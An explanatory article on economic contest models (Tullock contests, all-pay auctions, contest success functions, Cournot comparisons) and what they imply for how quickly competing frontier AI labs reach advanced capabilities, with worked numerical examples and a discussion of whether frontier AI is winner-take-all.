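# Contest models of technological races under diminishing returns

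## What a contest model of a race contains

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each competitor pays for its own effort and its reward depends on how it does relative to the others. Patent races, election campaigns and design competitions are contests, and the rivalry between the companies building the most advanced AI systems arguably is too. A contest model represents such a rivalry as a game with explicit rules. Economists use it to work out how hard the competitors will try and, when the prize is a new technology, how soon one of them will have it.

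The practical question is usually whether a change to the race would make the technology arrive sooner, and by how much. For example, a fourth laboratory might join three that are already racing, or all three might double their budgets.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works through an illustrative AI race that runs from the first model able to automate machine-learning engineering to a model that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The race takes 27.7 months with two competing labs, 18.0 with three and 14.6 with four; a fifth makes no further difference. If each of three labs instead doubles the compute (chips, data centres and electricity) it puts into research and nothing else changes, Gan's formula for the arrival date gives about 14.4 months. Adding a fourth lab has a similar effect. Each lab works alone on its own compute, so the fourth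 adds nothing to the others' progress, but it increases competition, and the labs respond by nearly doubling the share of compute they give to research, from 50% to 95%. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

The effect of adding a fourth laboratory is different in other models. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, found that with more firms each one spends less, yet the first invention comes sooner. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, let each firm run several projects at once and found that the amount of research in the market doesn't depend on the number of firms. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, study players who make repeated, costly attempts, with the prize going to the best result. When there is no limit on attempts, each extra competitor makes every player settle for a worse result.

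These answers differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about who competes, what effort costs, how effort becomes progress, how progress decides the prize, and which result the analyst cares about. An analyst settles these in roughly that order, then works out how the competitors will behave, and only then adds the fourth lab or doubles the budgets, with a different mistake possible at each step.

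### Where the tools came from

Economists built these models in three places at almost the same time. Loury and, a year later, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, studied how an industry's structure affects the pace of its research. They modeled patent races, in which two or more firms pursue the same new product or process (Belleflamme, 2014, *Patent races*). Dasgupta and Stiglitz concluded that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society.

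Gordon Tullock studied rent-seeking, in which people spend real resources trying to capture wealth through government favours such as subsidies. His 1980 article on efficient rent seeking, a subject he returned to in papers collected in *The Rent-Seeking Society*, supplied a formula, still widely used, for calculating each contestant's chance of winning from what everyone spends. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen (1981) modelled promotions inside companies as tournaments in which workers compete for rank, and the gap between the winner's pay and the loser's drives effort. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, later identified conditions under which these three kinds of game are strategically equivalent.

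The application of contest models to AI effectively starts with Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model as a one-shot game in which developers cut safety to improve their chance of winning. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out that players in a one-shot game can't watch a rival and respond. In their own model, two firms decide at every moment whether to keep going or stop.

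### Who competes, and what effort costs

The number of competitors, *n*, depends on who counts as a competitor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Gan models three labs, and Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, which they say may also stand for countries such as the United States and China. All of these numbers can be reasonable. A competitor matters to the model only if its effort changes the outcome or what the others do, and most of the 72 programmes presumably had no chance of reaching the front.

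The easy mistake at this step is to add a competitor without saying where its resources come from. Gan's fourth lab brings its own compute. Gan contrasts this approach with that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who start from a fixed pool of industry resources, so a new lab's chips come from the other labs. Adding a fourth lab is therefore a different experiment in each model, and the two could easily move the arrival date in opposite directions.

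Effort, *x*, is the money, labour or compute that a competitor spends on the race and does not get back if it loses. A lab that loses still owns its data centres and can use them to serve customers, so an analyst who counts the whole construction budget as effort overstates *x*, perhaps by a lot.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt make the simplest assumption about cost, charging players a fixed amount per attempt. *The effect of competition in contests* (2024) allows a general cost function that varies by type of competitor, and subtracts the cost from the prize to get the payoff. In some models of AI races, risk holds competitors back rather than expense. Gan's labs divide their compute between research, safety and customers, but Gan leaves customer revenue out of the payoff. The labs are restrained by the danger of going faster, since a catastrophe would wipe out their own stake too.

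### How effort becomes progress

Progress, *y*, is the technical advance that effort, *x*, produces. Effort has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less progress than the one before. The standard example is $y = \sqrt{x}$, under which four times the effort gives twice the progress.

| Effort spent | Progress made | Cost of the latest unit of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
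| 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 16 | 4 | 7 |

The last column describes the same technology from the other side: each further unit of progress costs more than the one before. This gives two ways of writing diminishing returns, and it's worth seeing why they amount to one model. Take two labs, a prize worth $V$, and let $p$ be the first lab's chance of winning, which depends on both labs' progress. If the first lab chooses its effort and pays for each unit at a price of 1, its expected payoff is

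$$V\,p(\sqrt{x_1},\sqrt{x_2}) - x_1.$$

Now suppose that the lab chooses its progress directly. To reach $y_1$ it needs effort $y_1^2$, so its payoff is

$$V\,p(y_1,y_2) - y_1^2.$$

Each choice in the first version corresponds to exactly one choice in the second, with the same chance of winning and the same cost, so the labs behave identically in both. Economists describe the first version as concave production with linear cost (a concave curve flattens as it rises) and the second as linear production with convex cost (a convex curve steepens). The same conversion works for any increasing, concave production function $f$ that starts from zero, not only the square root. The cost of reaching $y$ is the inverse, $f^{-1}(y)$, which is convex.

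It is a mistake to use both at once without intending the combined effect. If an analyst writes $y = \sqrt{x}$ because research gets harder, and adds a cost of $x^2$ because budgets get tighter, the cost of achieving progress $y$ becomes $y^4$. There may be a case for a cost that rises this steeply.

Progress can speed up over time even under diminishing returns, which describe how progress responds to effort at a given state of the technology. In Gan's calibration, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. But compute doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive over the period as the models help with it. The labs therefore need about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and about 3 months for the second.

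The growth in compute also explains why doubling research compute gives 14.4 months there, rather than the 12.7 months found by dividing 18 by 1.41. A faster lab reaches each later stage earlier, when it has fewer chips installed. Loury also allows returns to rise up to some scale and fall after it, which seems right for projects that achieve little until they have a minimum of staff or equipment.

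### How progress decides the prize

The prize, $V$, is what a competitor gains by winning, beyond what it would have had anyway. It could be a patent, a contract or a lead in the market. A contest success function is the rule that converts all competitors' effort or progress into each one's chance of winning the prize, or share of it. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) describes the Tullock family of these rules, which has a single parameter. When the parameter is zero, effort has no influence and a plain lottery decides who gets the prize. When it is infinite, the highest effort wins for certain, and economists call the contest an all-pay auction.

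Mike Munger, a political scientist at Duke University, runs the extreme version in class. He offers $100 to the student who puts the most money in an envelope, and he keeps the contents of every envelope. A student who bids $30 against a rival's $31 gets no prize and loses the $30. The Cato Institute has reprinted the example.

Most technological races probably fall between the lottery and the auction. In Gan's calibration, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third when all three labs are level.

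Second place in a technological race may be worth a great deal, and an analyst who assumes that the winner takes everything will generally predict too much effort. *Publish or Perish*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, criticizes patent scholars for making this assumption and points out that a firm about to lose can publish its findings to stop its rival from getting the patent. Ozdenoren and Erkurt deliberately hold the prize fixed to isolate the effect of competition on search, but they concede that an AI laboratory's earnings depend on the quality of its own result and that more than one laboratory can profit.

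### Which result counts

*Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) lists three objectives that contest theorists have studied widely: total effort, the highest effort, and the sum of the top few efforts. Fudenberg and Koh look at the frontier, the higher of their two firms' technology levels, because disaster risk in their model depends only on that level. Gan reports an arrival date and a probability of catastrophe.

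Which of two industries looks better can depend on whether we measure total progress or the progress of the best lab. Suppose that a lab spending effort $x$ makes progress $y = \sqrt{x}$. In one industry two labs spend 9 and 1, and in another two labs spend 5 each, so total effort is 10 in both. Total progress is higher in the second industry, at about 4.5 compared with 4, but the best lab in the first has reached 3, while both labs in the second have reached only about 2.2.

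An analyst who wants to know when a technology will first exist needs the competitors' best result. Total spending is easier to find, but it is not a substitute. It is also a mistake to assume that the competitors share the analyst's goal. A lab in a contest wants the prize, and it cares how soon the world gets the technology only so far as an early date helps it win or brings its reward forward.

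### Finding the equilibrium, and finding it again

Once the five parts are specified, the analyst looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, two labs might compete for a prize worth 100, with each able to spend either 10 or 30. If they spend the same, each has an even chance of winning. If one spends more, it wins three times in four. When both spend 10, each expects 50 from the prize and keeps 40 after costs. This is not an equilibrium, because either lab could switch to 30, expect 75 and keep 45. When both spend 30, each keeps only 20, but a lab that cut back to 10 would expect 25 and keep 15. Both spending 30 is therefore the equilibrium, although both labs would be better off if both spent 10.

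An equilibrium in fixed amounts doesn't always exist. In Munger's auction with two students, if one bids $30, the other does best with $31, and then the first would rather have bid $32, or nothing. In such cases, competitors randomise their bids in equilibrium.

The analyst can pose the opening question only at this point, by changing one part of the model and finding the equilibrium again. The most common error is not recalculating the equilibrium. The figure of 14.4 months for doubled research compute has this flaw because it holds every lab's research share at 50%, and labs with twice the compute might well choose a different share. Gan's figure of 14.6 months for four labs does include the labs' response.

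In Curtis Taylor's 1995 model of research tournaments, firms search for a limited time and the best result wins. Taylor claimed that each extra contestant lowers the standard at which firms stop searching. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that his derivation accounted for the sharing of the prize among more claimants, but not for the change in the distribution of results that a firm has to beat. When search costs are low, this omitted effect is the larger one, and an extra competitor makes each firm hold out for a better result.

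## Deciding whether the race is a contest or a market

Before looking for an equilibrium, an analyst has to decide which kind of competition the race resembles, because diminishing returns restrain effort much more in some kinds than in others. Most firms compete without being in a contest. For example, a bakery that makes more bread sells more bread, whether or not the bakery across town also makes more.

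### Diminishing returns in a market

Suppose a firm turns $x$ units of input into $\sqrt{x}$ units of output, pays 1 for each unit of input and sells each unit of output for 10. The firm is a price taker, too small for its sales to affect the price. Going from 24 to 25 units of input adds about 1.01 to its revenue, slightly more than the extra unit costs. Going from 25 to 26 adds about 0.99. The firm therefore stops at 25, where it produces 5 units and earns 50 in revenue and 25 in profit.

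A second firm of the same kind also produces 5 units, without reducing the first firm's output. Together they produce 10 units from 50 units of input, while one firm using all 50 would produce only about 7. Diminishing returns inside each firm are therefore a reason to have more firms, provided that their outputs add up, as loaves of bread do. The outputs of two labs that make the same discovery do not add up.

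Price taking poorly describes an industry with three or four large firms. Economists often use Cournot competition instead, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the total determines a common price. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. With two firms, each sells 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 900. Either firm would earn 899 if it alone sold one unit more or less.

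Production here has no diminishing returns because every unit costs the same. Demand limits output instead, because an extra unit lowers the price of everything the firm already sells. A third firm would cut each firm's sales to 22.5 units but raise the total from 60 to 67.5. Loury's result for research follows the same pattern.

### What a fixed prize changes

Now suppose two labs divide a fixed prize of 100 in proportion to what they spend. In equilibrium each lab spends 25, takes in 50 and keeps 25, just as the price-taking firm does. But if both labs cut their spending to 1, each would still take in 50, whereas two price-taking firms that both cut their input to 1 would take in only 10 each.

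Whatever one lab gains by spending more, the other loses, so the return to the labs' effort is all business stealing. A Cournot firm also hurts its rival when it sells more, because the price falls for both, but its customers gain from the lower price.

Rivalry can keep effort worthwhile even when that effort produces little. If the price-taking firm's productivity halves, it cuts its input from 25 to 6.25. If research becomes half as productive for both labs, each still spends 25, because its share depends only on how its research compares with the other's.

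*Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly* (Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin, 2025) compares the two kinds of competition within one industry. A company owns two plants that sell the same product, and each plant's manager decides how much to make. If the company pays each manager a percentage of the plant's profit, the managers behave like Cournot competitors. If it pays a fixed bonus to the manager whose plant earns the higher profit, total output is 50% higher. With the demand and costs above, output rises from 60 to 90, the price falls to 10 and neither plant makes any profit.

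This happens because the manager who sells more also earns more whenever the price is above cost. Each manager therefore has a reason to expand until the price falls to cost, even though expanding reduces the profits of both plants.

Replacing a market with a contest changes output most when the products are near-copies of each other. Suppose a unit sold by one plant lowers the other plant's price by only half as much as it lowers the seller's own price. Total output is then 72 when managers share profits and 90 when they compete for the bonus. If the two products don't compete at all, total output is 90 under both schemes.

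A contest can also be a special case of a market. *Markets for Influence* (Menezes and Quiggin, 2009) builds on an earlier proof that the standard Tullock contest is equivalent to a Cournot market in which customers' total spending never changes, so doubling the industry's output halves the price. For the two labs above, the price would be 100 divided by their combined effort, so total revenue is always 100 and each lab's share of it is its share of the effort. In other oligopolies (markets with a few large sellers), the firms' choices determine both the size of the prize and how they divide it. Whether a race is a contest or a market therefore depends partly on how much the industry's total revenue responds to what the competitors do.

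Even if the race is a contest, how much the competitors spend depends on what they commit to. Menezes and Quiggin treat contests as markets in which competitors buy influence, such as votes, and the price of influence rises as they buy more. Two competitors together spend half the value of the prize if each commits to a budget, a third if each commits to a quantity of influence, and all of it if each names a price. A bigger budget is tempting because it drives up the price of influence, so a rival with a fixed budget gets less. A rival committed to a quantity would pay the higher price and get as much as before. Labs bidding for the same few researchers may be in a market like this, and an analyst would need to know what they commit to in order to predict their spending.

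### Two examples with opposite results

Fudenberg and Koh apply their model of an AI race to both a contest and a Cournot market. In each case they calculate the proportional increase in a firm's income when it moves slightly ahead of a rival it was level with. They use a proportional measure because firms in the model weigh the gain against a risk of losing all future income.

In the first example, which they call a score contest, a firm with technology $y_1$ facing a rival with technology $y_2$ earns

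$$\pi_1 = A_0e^{\beta y_1}\times\frac{e^{\gamma y_1}}{e^{\gamma y_1}+e^{\gamma y_2}}.$$

The first factor is the prize, which grows with the firm's own technology at the rate $\beta$. The second is the firm's share, and $\gamma$ measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises that share. If the firm advances slightly, the prize grows at the rate $\beta$ and the share grows at the rate $\gamma$ multiplied by the fraction that the rival still holds. When the firms are level that fraction is one half, so the total gain is

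$$\beta+\frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

The firm's proportional incentive to advance does not depend on the technology level, so it is the same whether both firms are far along or just starting.

In the second example, the firms are Cournot competitors and better technology lowers the cost of production. At technology level $t$ the unit cost is $c=c_0e^{-\delta t}$, so each step removes the same fraction of whatever cost is left. If customers would pay at most $a$ for the first unit, a firm that is level with its rival gains

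$$\frac{4\delta c}{a-c}.$$

The table uses $a=5$ and $c_0=\delta=1$ for the Cournot market. For the score contest, it uses $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=1$, which are the values in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations.

| Technology level of both firms | Unit cost in the Cournot market | Proportional gain, Cournot market | Proportional gain, score contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
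| 1 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The Cournot gain shrinks because less and less cost remains to be removed. Even if both firms could produce at zero cost, each would earn only 56% more than at the start. A larger market also reduces the proportional gain, since firms with wide margins gain relatively little from lower costs. With $a=10$, the proportional gain at the start is 0.44 rather than 1.00.

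These examples don't establish that incentives last in contests and fade in markets. When $\gamma$ is zero in the score contest, there is no rivalry, because each firm gets half the prize whatever it does. The incentive is still constant, at $\beta$, because the prize keeps growing. Incentives could also stay constant in a market where better technology created new products, not only cheaper versions of old ones.

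It is more useful to compare how much of the gain remains when the rival advances by the same amount. In the score contest, the shares stay equal, so the gain falls from 0.8 to $\beta = 0.3$. If the prize were fixed ($\beta=0$), nothing would remain. In the Cournot market, exactly half the gain remains at every level, because lower costs let both firms sell more.

Both gains are also measured per unit of progress. In Fudenberg and Koh, technology advances at a steady pace until a firm stops, and the firm doesn't pay for each step. Suppose instead that a lab pays for effort $x$ and its progress is $\sqrt{x}$. An extra unit of effort then adds a tenth as much progress at level 10 as at level 1. With a fixed prize, the payoff from that unit is also a tenth as large, so a constant incentive to progress doesn't cancel diminishing returns to effort.

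### Whether leads count as differences or as ratios

The constant incentive in the score contest depends on another assumption, that shares follow the difference between the two firms' scores. Suppose instead that they follow the ratio, so that a lab with progress $y$ facing a rival with progress $z$ gets the share

$$\frac{y}{y+z}.$$

When both labs have made the same progress $y$, the proportional gain from further progress is $1/(2y)$ per unit. This gain shrinks from 0.5 at $y=1$ to 0.05 at $y=10$, even though the prize is fixed and the rivalry is just as direct. A lab that leads by 2 to 1 gets 67% of the prize, while one that leads by 11 to 10 gets only 52%. In a difference contest with $\gamma=1$, a lab with a one-unit lead gets 73% of the prize in both cases.

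Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two forms and objected to the ratio form because a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any. Two competitors can therefore never be at peace in equilibrium, because if neither makes an effort, each has half the prize and either could take all of it with the slightest effort.

In the difference form, a side that spends nothing still keeps a share of the prize, so peace is possible. Hirshleifer gives an example with a prize of 100 and $\gamma=0.04$. A first unit of effort raises a side's share by about one percentage point, which is worth only as much as the effort itself, so neither side gains by starting a fight. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66 and takes 93%, while the second spends nothing and keeps the remaining 7%.

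The two forms also differ in when extra effort helps most. In the difference form, it always helps most when the sides are level. Hirshleifer thought this realistic for war, where a slightly larger army has a great advantage over a slightly smaller one. In the ratio form with a contest exponent $r$ of 3, extra effort helps most when a side's effort is about 79% of its opponent's. When $r$ is 1 or less, each further unit helps less than the one before.

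Hirshleifer suggested the ratio form for battles on open ground with full information, and the difference form where the losing side has refuges or the winner tires. Existing customers may be such a refuge. A lab that stopped all research tomorrow would go on selling its current model for a while, which fits the difference form because a side that makes no effort still keeps a share. Over several years the lab would probably lose nearly all its customers, so the ratio form seems to fit better over that period.

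*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives the ratio and difference forms from axioms, which are simple properties that a contest might have. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya) explains the axiom that distinguishes each form. The ratio form follows if the chances of winning stay the same when everyone multiplies their effort by the same number, and the difference form follows if they stay the same when everyone adds the same amount of effort.

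An analyst can turn these axioms into a question about the industry. Suppose a lab spending 100 has a two-thirds chance of beating a lab spending 50. What would its chance be if both labs doubled their spending? Under the ratio form it would still be two thirds, while under the difference form it would rise to 80%, because the gap has doubled. If both labs instead added 50, the chance would stay at two thirds under the difference form and fall to 60% under the ratio form.

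The way luck affects results also helps in choosing between the difference and ratio forms. Jia and colleagues show that the difference form arises when a competitor's result is its effort plus a random amount, and the ratio form when its result is its effort multiplied by a random amount, given particular distributions of luck in each case. If bigger research programmes also have bigger surprises, the ratio form is the more natural choice. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes forms between the two.

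Both derivations also assume that the contest between any two competitors depends only on their own efforts. A new lab must then take customers from the existing labs in proportion to their shares. This would be wrong if the new lab sold a close copy of one existing lab's model, because most of its customers would come from that lab.

The choice between the difference form and the ratio form depends on what the analyst measures. The difference form becomes the ratio form if the score is the logarithm of effort, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the score. Customers may then respond to differences in product quality while labs compete on ratios of spending. Both forms describe the same contest in this case, and a disagreement about which is right may only be about units.

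Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest “additive”?*, give a general condition for a related case, in which a result depends on both effort and skill. The contest is equivalent to one where effort and skill are added together if the rate at which one can replace the other is a function of effort multiplied by a function of skill. This condition holds when the result depends on effort multiplied by skill.

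In the difference form, if each unit of effort costs the same and the competitors value the prize differently, there is no equilibrium in which both choose fixed, positive amounts of effort. Hirshleifer notes that rising costs can restore such an equilibrium. Diminishing returns make each unit of progress cost more than the last, so a model in which the outcome depends on progress rather than effort may avoid the problem.

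### Four questions to ask about an industry

An analyst can place a race between the two extremes by asking:

- Is the prize fixed? If the industry's total revenue grows as the technology improves, part of the return to effort comes from new demand, as in a market.
- Does second place pay? The more the runner-up earns, the less a competitor loses by falling behind.
- Can customers switch? If they can't, an early lead may last for years. If they can, even a small lead may attract many customers, but only until a rival passes it.
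- Would equal progress by all leave payoffs unchanged? If so, the whole return to progress is business stealing.

A race is less decisive at any given moment when customers want different things. Easy switching, which people often cite as evidence against a winner-take-all race, does make a permanent monopoly less likely. But if every customer moved at once to the best product, competition for each month's business would still be an all-pay auction.

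### Whether frontier AI is winner-take-all

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published detailed accounts when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that figure for the first half of the year. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives $1.16 billion for the same months of 2025, so revenue had risen about fourteenfold. An amended filing in November gave $33.24 billion for the nine months to the end of September, about $17 billion of it from the third quarter, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Part-year results in such filings are usually unaudited, so all of these figures are best treated as unaudited.

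Anthropic's growth is hard to reconcile with a fixed prize. It took in more in three months than in the previous six, and if all the new revenue had come from rivals, they would have lost roughly as much. Still, an analyst can't tell from one company's revenue how much of its growth came from new demand and how much from customers leaving other labs. That would require the rivals' revenue for the same months, which private companies don't have to publish.

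The filing also reports a net loss, which is a misleading measure of Anthropic's effort in the race. Of the $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year, $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment for the company's higher valuation, according to a report in The Register that Tsai also quotes. The operating loss was $693 million.

Competitors can also profit from each other's success. In another report that Tsai quotes, Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register writes that much of Anthropic's computing power depends on customers that also compete with it. A company that sells computing power to a rival lab earns something even if the rival has the better model. That income is a kind of second prize, though only for companies that own data centres.

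In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI can support several firms. They are law professors writing mainly against the idea that the United States must win a race with China, but much of their case also applies to companies. They say that AI has no finish line and few network effects (where a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join). Rivals copy advances quickly. Users increasingly treat models as interchangeable and choose between them on cost and convenience. Some care more about speed, style or reliability than about having the most capable system.

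Arbel and Tokson's evidence on switching consists mostly of industry commentary, including a Google engineer's internal memo claiming that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. They add that labs change places on the leaderboards every month. This turnover shows that technical leads are short, but not that customers switch suppliers when the lead changes. Figures on how many businesses switch, and how soon after a rival's release, would be much stronger evidence. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides and say it's hard to know whether lasting advantages will emerge.

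Second place may pay poorly even if several firms survive. If AI models are interchangeable, labs may cut prices until none of them makes much profit, and the gains go to customers.

The winner-take-all view mostly concerns a different prize, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, say that large firms invest heavily in AGI partly because the winner may take everything. The first lab to build AGI might use it to improve its own systems, and its lead would then grow instead of shrinking. Even so, Naudé and colleagues conclude from their model that the possibility of a second prize may be important.

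Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement could produce a lasting lead, but doubt that it would. They expect diminishing returns to continue, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits, and they expect rivals to catch up once their own systems can improve themselves. This is probably the central disagreement. A lead of a few months could decide the race if self-improvement lets the leader advance faster than rivals can imitate it, but might bring only a few months of extra sales if returns keep diminishing. Today's revenue is weak evidence either way, because the self-improvement argument is about systems more capable than those now on sale.

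The test of equal progress also has a mixed result. Revenue has risen while the labs' models have improved together, so equal progress probably raises payoffs, although some of the growth may come from customers catching up with older models. But Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer that. If they meant it, part of a lab's gain from speed is its position relative to the others, though fear of the technology could also explain their answers.

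Diminishing returns affect which form of contest fits. Arbel and Tokson say that scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, show log-linear returns, meaning that each doubling of resources adds roughly the same improvement. If customers respond to differences in performance, the labs are in a ratio contest over compute. Doubling compute gives a lab the same advantage at any scale, but each doubling costs twice as much as the one before, so if the prize is fixed, another doubling would eventually cost more than it is worth.

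A reasonable model of frontier AI would give each lab both sales in a growing market, where several firms can earn money, and a chance at a much larger prize for reaching some decisive capability first. The modeler has to judge how much weight the labs themselves put on the prize, because their beliefs determine what they spend now. A lab that sees even a modest chance that the prize is real may spend far more than its sales would justify.

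## Working out how hard each competitor tries

What a lab will spend on a prize depends on how much an extra unit of spending improves its chance of winning. The ratio form of contest, in Gordon Tullock's version, gives the simplest answer. If lab *i* spends $x_i$, its chance of winning is

$$p_i=\frac{x_i^r}{x_1^r+\dots+x_n^r}.$$

The contest exponent $r$ sets how strongly the odds respond to spending. A lab that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three if $r$ is 1, and four times in five if $r$ is 2.

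### The Tullock equilibrium

Each lab chooses its spending to maximise $Vp-x$. Suppose it spends 1% more. Its own term, $x^r$, rises by about $r$%. But that term is also part of the sum underneath, so its chance of winning rises by only $r(1-p)$%. The increase therefore brings in $0.01\times r(1-p)\times pV$ and costs $0.01\times x$. The lab stops where the two are equal, which gives

$$x=r\,p(1-p)\,V.$$

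Identical labs that all spend the same amount each have a chance of $1/n$. Putting that in for $p$ gives the symmetric equilibrium:

$$x=\frac{r(n-1)V}{n^2},\qquad nx=\frac{r(n-1)V}{n}.$$

With two labs, a prize of 100 and $r=1$, each lab spends 25, as in the previous section. *Strategy In Contests* (Konrad, 2007), a survey of the field, also covers the solution for any number of players. With $n$ labs, dissipation, the share of the prize that the labs spend in total, is $r(n-1)/n$. At $r=1$ it is a half with two labs and three quarters with four.

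The formula works only if $r$ is no greater than $n/(n-1)$. Above that limit, each lab would spend more than the $V/n$ it expects to win. It would do better to spend nothing, so spending that much is not an equilibrium. The limit is 2 for two labs, 1.5 for three and 1.33 for four.

When $r=1.8$, two labs each spend 45 and expect a profit of 5. For three labs, the formula gives spending of 40 each, but each lab's expected winnings are only 33.3. In one equilibrium, two labs still spend 45 each and the third stays out because it would lose money at any level of spending. The model therefore determines how many labs compete, and an analyst who fixes that number in advance can get a meaningless answer.

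### Separating diminishing returns from decisiveness

The exponent $r$ mixes two things. Suppose that spending produces progress $y=x^a$, where a smaller $a$ means that returns diminish faster, and that the odds of winning depend on $y^m$, where $m$ measures decisiveness. Since $y^m=x^{am}$, the labs are in a Tullock contest over spending with

$$r=a\,m.$$

The table shows two labs competing for 100 when $a=0.5$, so that progress is the square root of spending.

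| Decisiveness, *m* | Exponent, *r* | Spending by each lab | Progress by each lab | Expected profit of each lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 3.54 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 5.00 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 | 7.07 | 0 |

Moving from $m=1$ to $m=4$ quadruples spending but only doubles progress. The technology is the same in every row, but a small lead is worth more in the last one, so the labs spend more and their profit falls to zero.

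A larger prize has a similar effect. Doubling $V$ doubles what each lab spends, which raises progress by a factor of $2^a$, or 1.41 in this example. Doubling progress would require a prize four times as large.

Diminishing returns reduce spending in this model. If $a$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while $m$ stays at 4, each lab cuts its spending from 50 to 25 and its progress falls from 7.07 to 2.24. In the previous section, halving both labs' productivity at every scale did not reduce their spending. A lower $a$ does, because outspending a rival then brings a smaller relative lead, which gives the labs less reason to spend.

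### When the highest effort always wins

In the all-pay auction, as with Munger's students, no fixed level of spending is stable, because a rival can always spend slightly more or drop out. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out how competitors randomise their spending instead.

Let $F(x)$ be the chance that a lab spends $x$ or less. A lab that spends $x$ beats all $n-1$ rivals with probability $F(x)^{n-1}$, so its expected profit is $V F(x)^{n-1}-x$. It will mix different amounts only if they all pay equally well. Zero is one of those amounts and pays nothing, so they must all pay nothing:

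$$F(x)=\left(\frac{x}{V}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

With two labs and a prize of 100, each lab is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100, and spends 50 on average. With three labs the average is 33.3, and each lab spends less than 25 half the time. In general, $n$ labs competing for a prize $V$ each spend $V/n$ on average, so their total spending equals the prize on average, which economists call full dissipation. In any single race the total can differ from the prize, and with two labs it exceeds the prize half the time.

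Describing budgets as random can be sensible even if a lab's managers don't choose at random. If each competitor has costs that its rivals can't see and that could lie anywhere in some range, it picks a definite budget. Its rivals still face a spread of possible budgets because they don't know whose costs are low. *The effect of competition in contests* covers this case and shows that a model with many possible cost levels approximates it.

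With three or more identical labs, the symmetric equilibrium is one of many. Baye and colleagues describe others in which two labs randomize their spending between zero and the full value of the prize, while a third spends nothing half the time and otherwise spends between a quarter of the prize and all of it. The third lab may even stay out. Every lab still expects zero profit and total spending still averages $V$, but an analyst can't predict how many labs will compete just from knowing that there are three equal ones.

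In the all-pay auction, diminishing returns reduce the progress labs make from their spending but don't change how much they spend. The lab that spends more still makes more progress, however small the difference, so it still wins. If progress is the square root of spending, average progress is 6.67 for each of two labs. This is less than the 7.07 in the last row of the table, although average spending is 50 in both cases. Compared with spending 50 every year, a lab gains less progress in a year when it spends 90 than it loses in a year when it spends 10.

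In any contest for this prize, two such labs can make an average progress of at most 7.07 each, because together they won't knowingly spend more than the prize is worth. Average progress is therefore highest when the contest is decisive enough that the labs spend the prize's full value, but still leaves some room for luck. Whichever lab gets further does make more progress in the auction, which matters if only the best result counts.

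### What unequal ability does

The formula $x=r\,p(1-p)V$ also shows why labs put in more effort when the race is close. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when a lab has an even chance of winning. If a lab will probably win, or probably lose, spending 1% more changes its chance of winning by less.

Suppose one lab pays 1 per unit of research, a weaker lab pays 1.67, and the prize is worth 100 to each. Baye and colleagues show that the weaker lab chooses the same amount of research as it would if it paid 1 per unit and valued the prize at only 60. The table measures research in these units, and its Tullock column uses $r=1$.

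| | Tullock contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Research by the stronger lab | 23.4 | 30 |
| Research by the weaker lab | 14.1 | 18 |
| Total research | 37.5 | 48 |
| Total if both labs paid 1 per unit | 50 | 100 |
| Stronger lab's chance of winning | 62.5% | 70% |

The stronger lab reduces its effort slightly in the Tullock contest, from 25 to 23.4, and much more in the auction, from 50 to 30. In the auction, the weaker lab never exerts more than 60 units of effort, because 60 units would cost it as much as the prize is worth. The stronger lab could therefore guarantee a win by exerting 60 units, leaving it with 40, which is also its average payoff in equilibrium. The weaker lab makes no effort 40% of the time.

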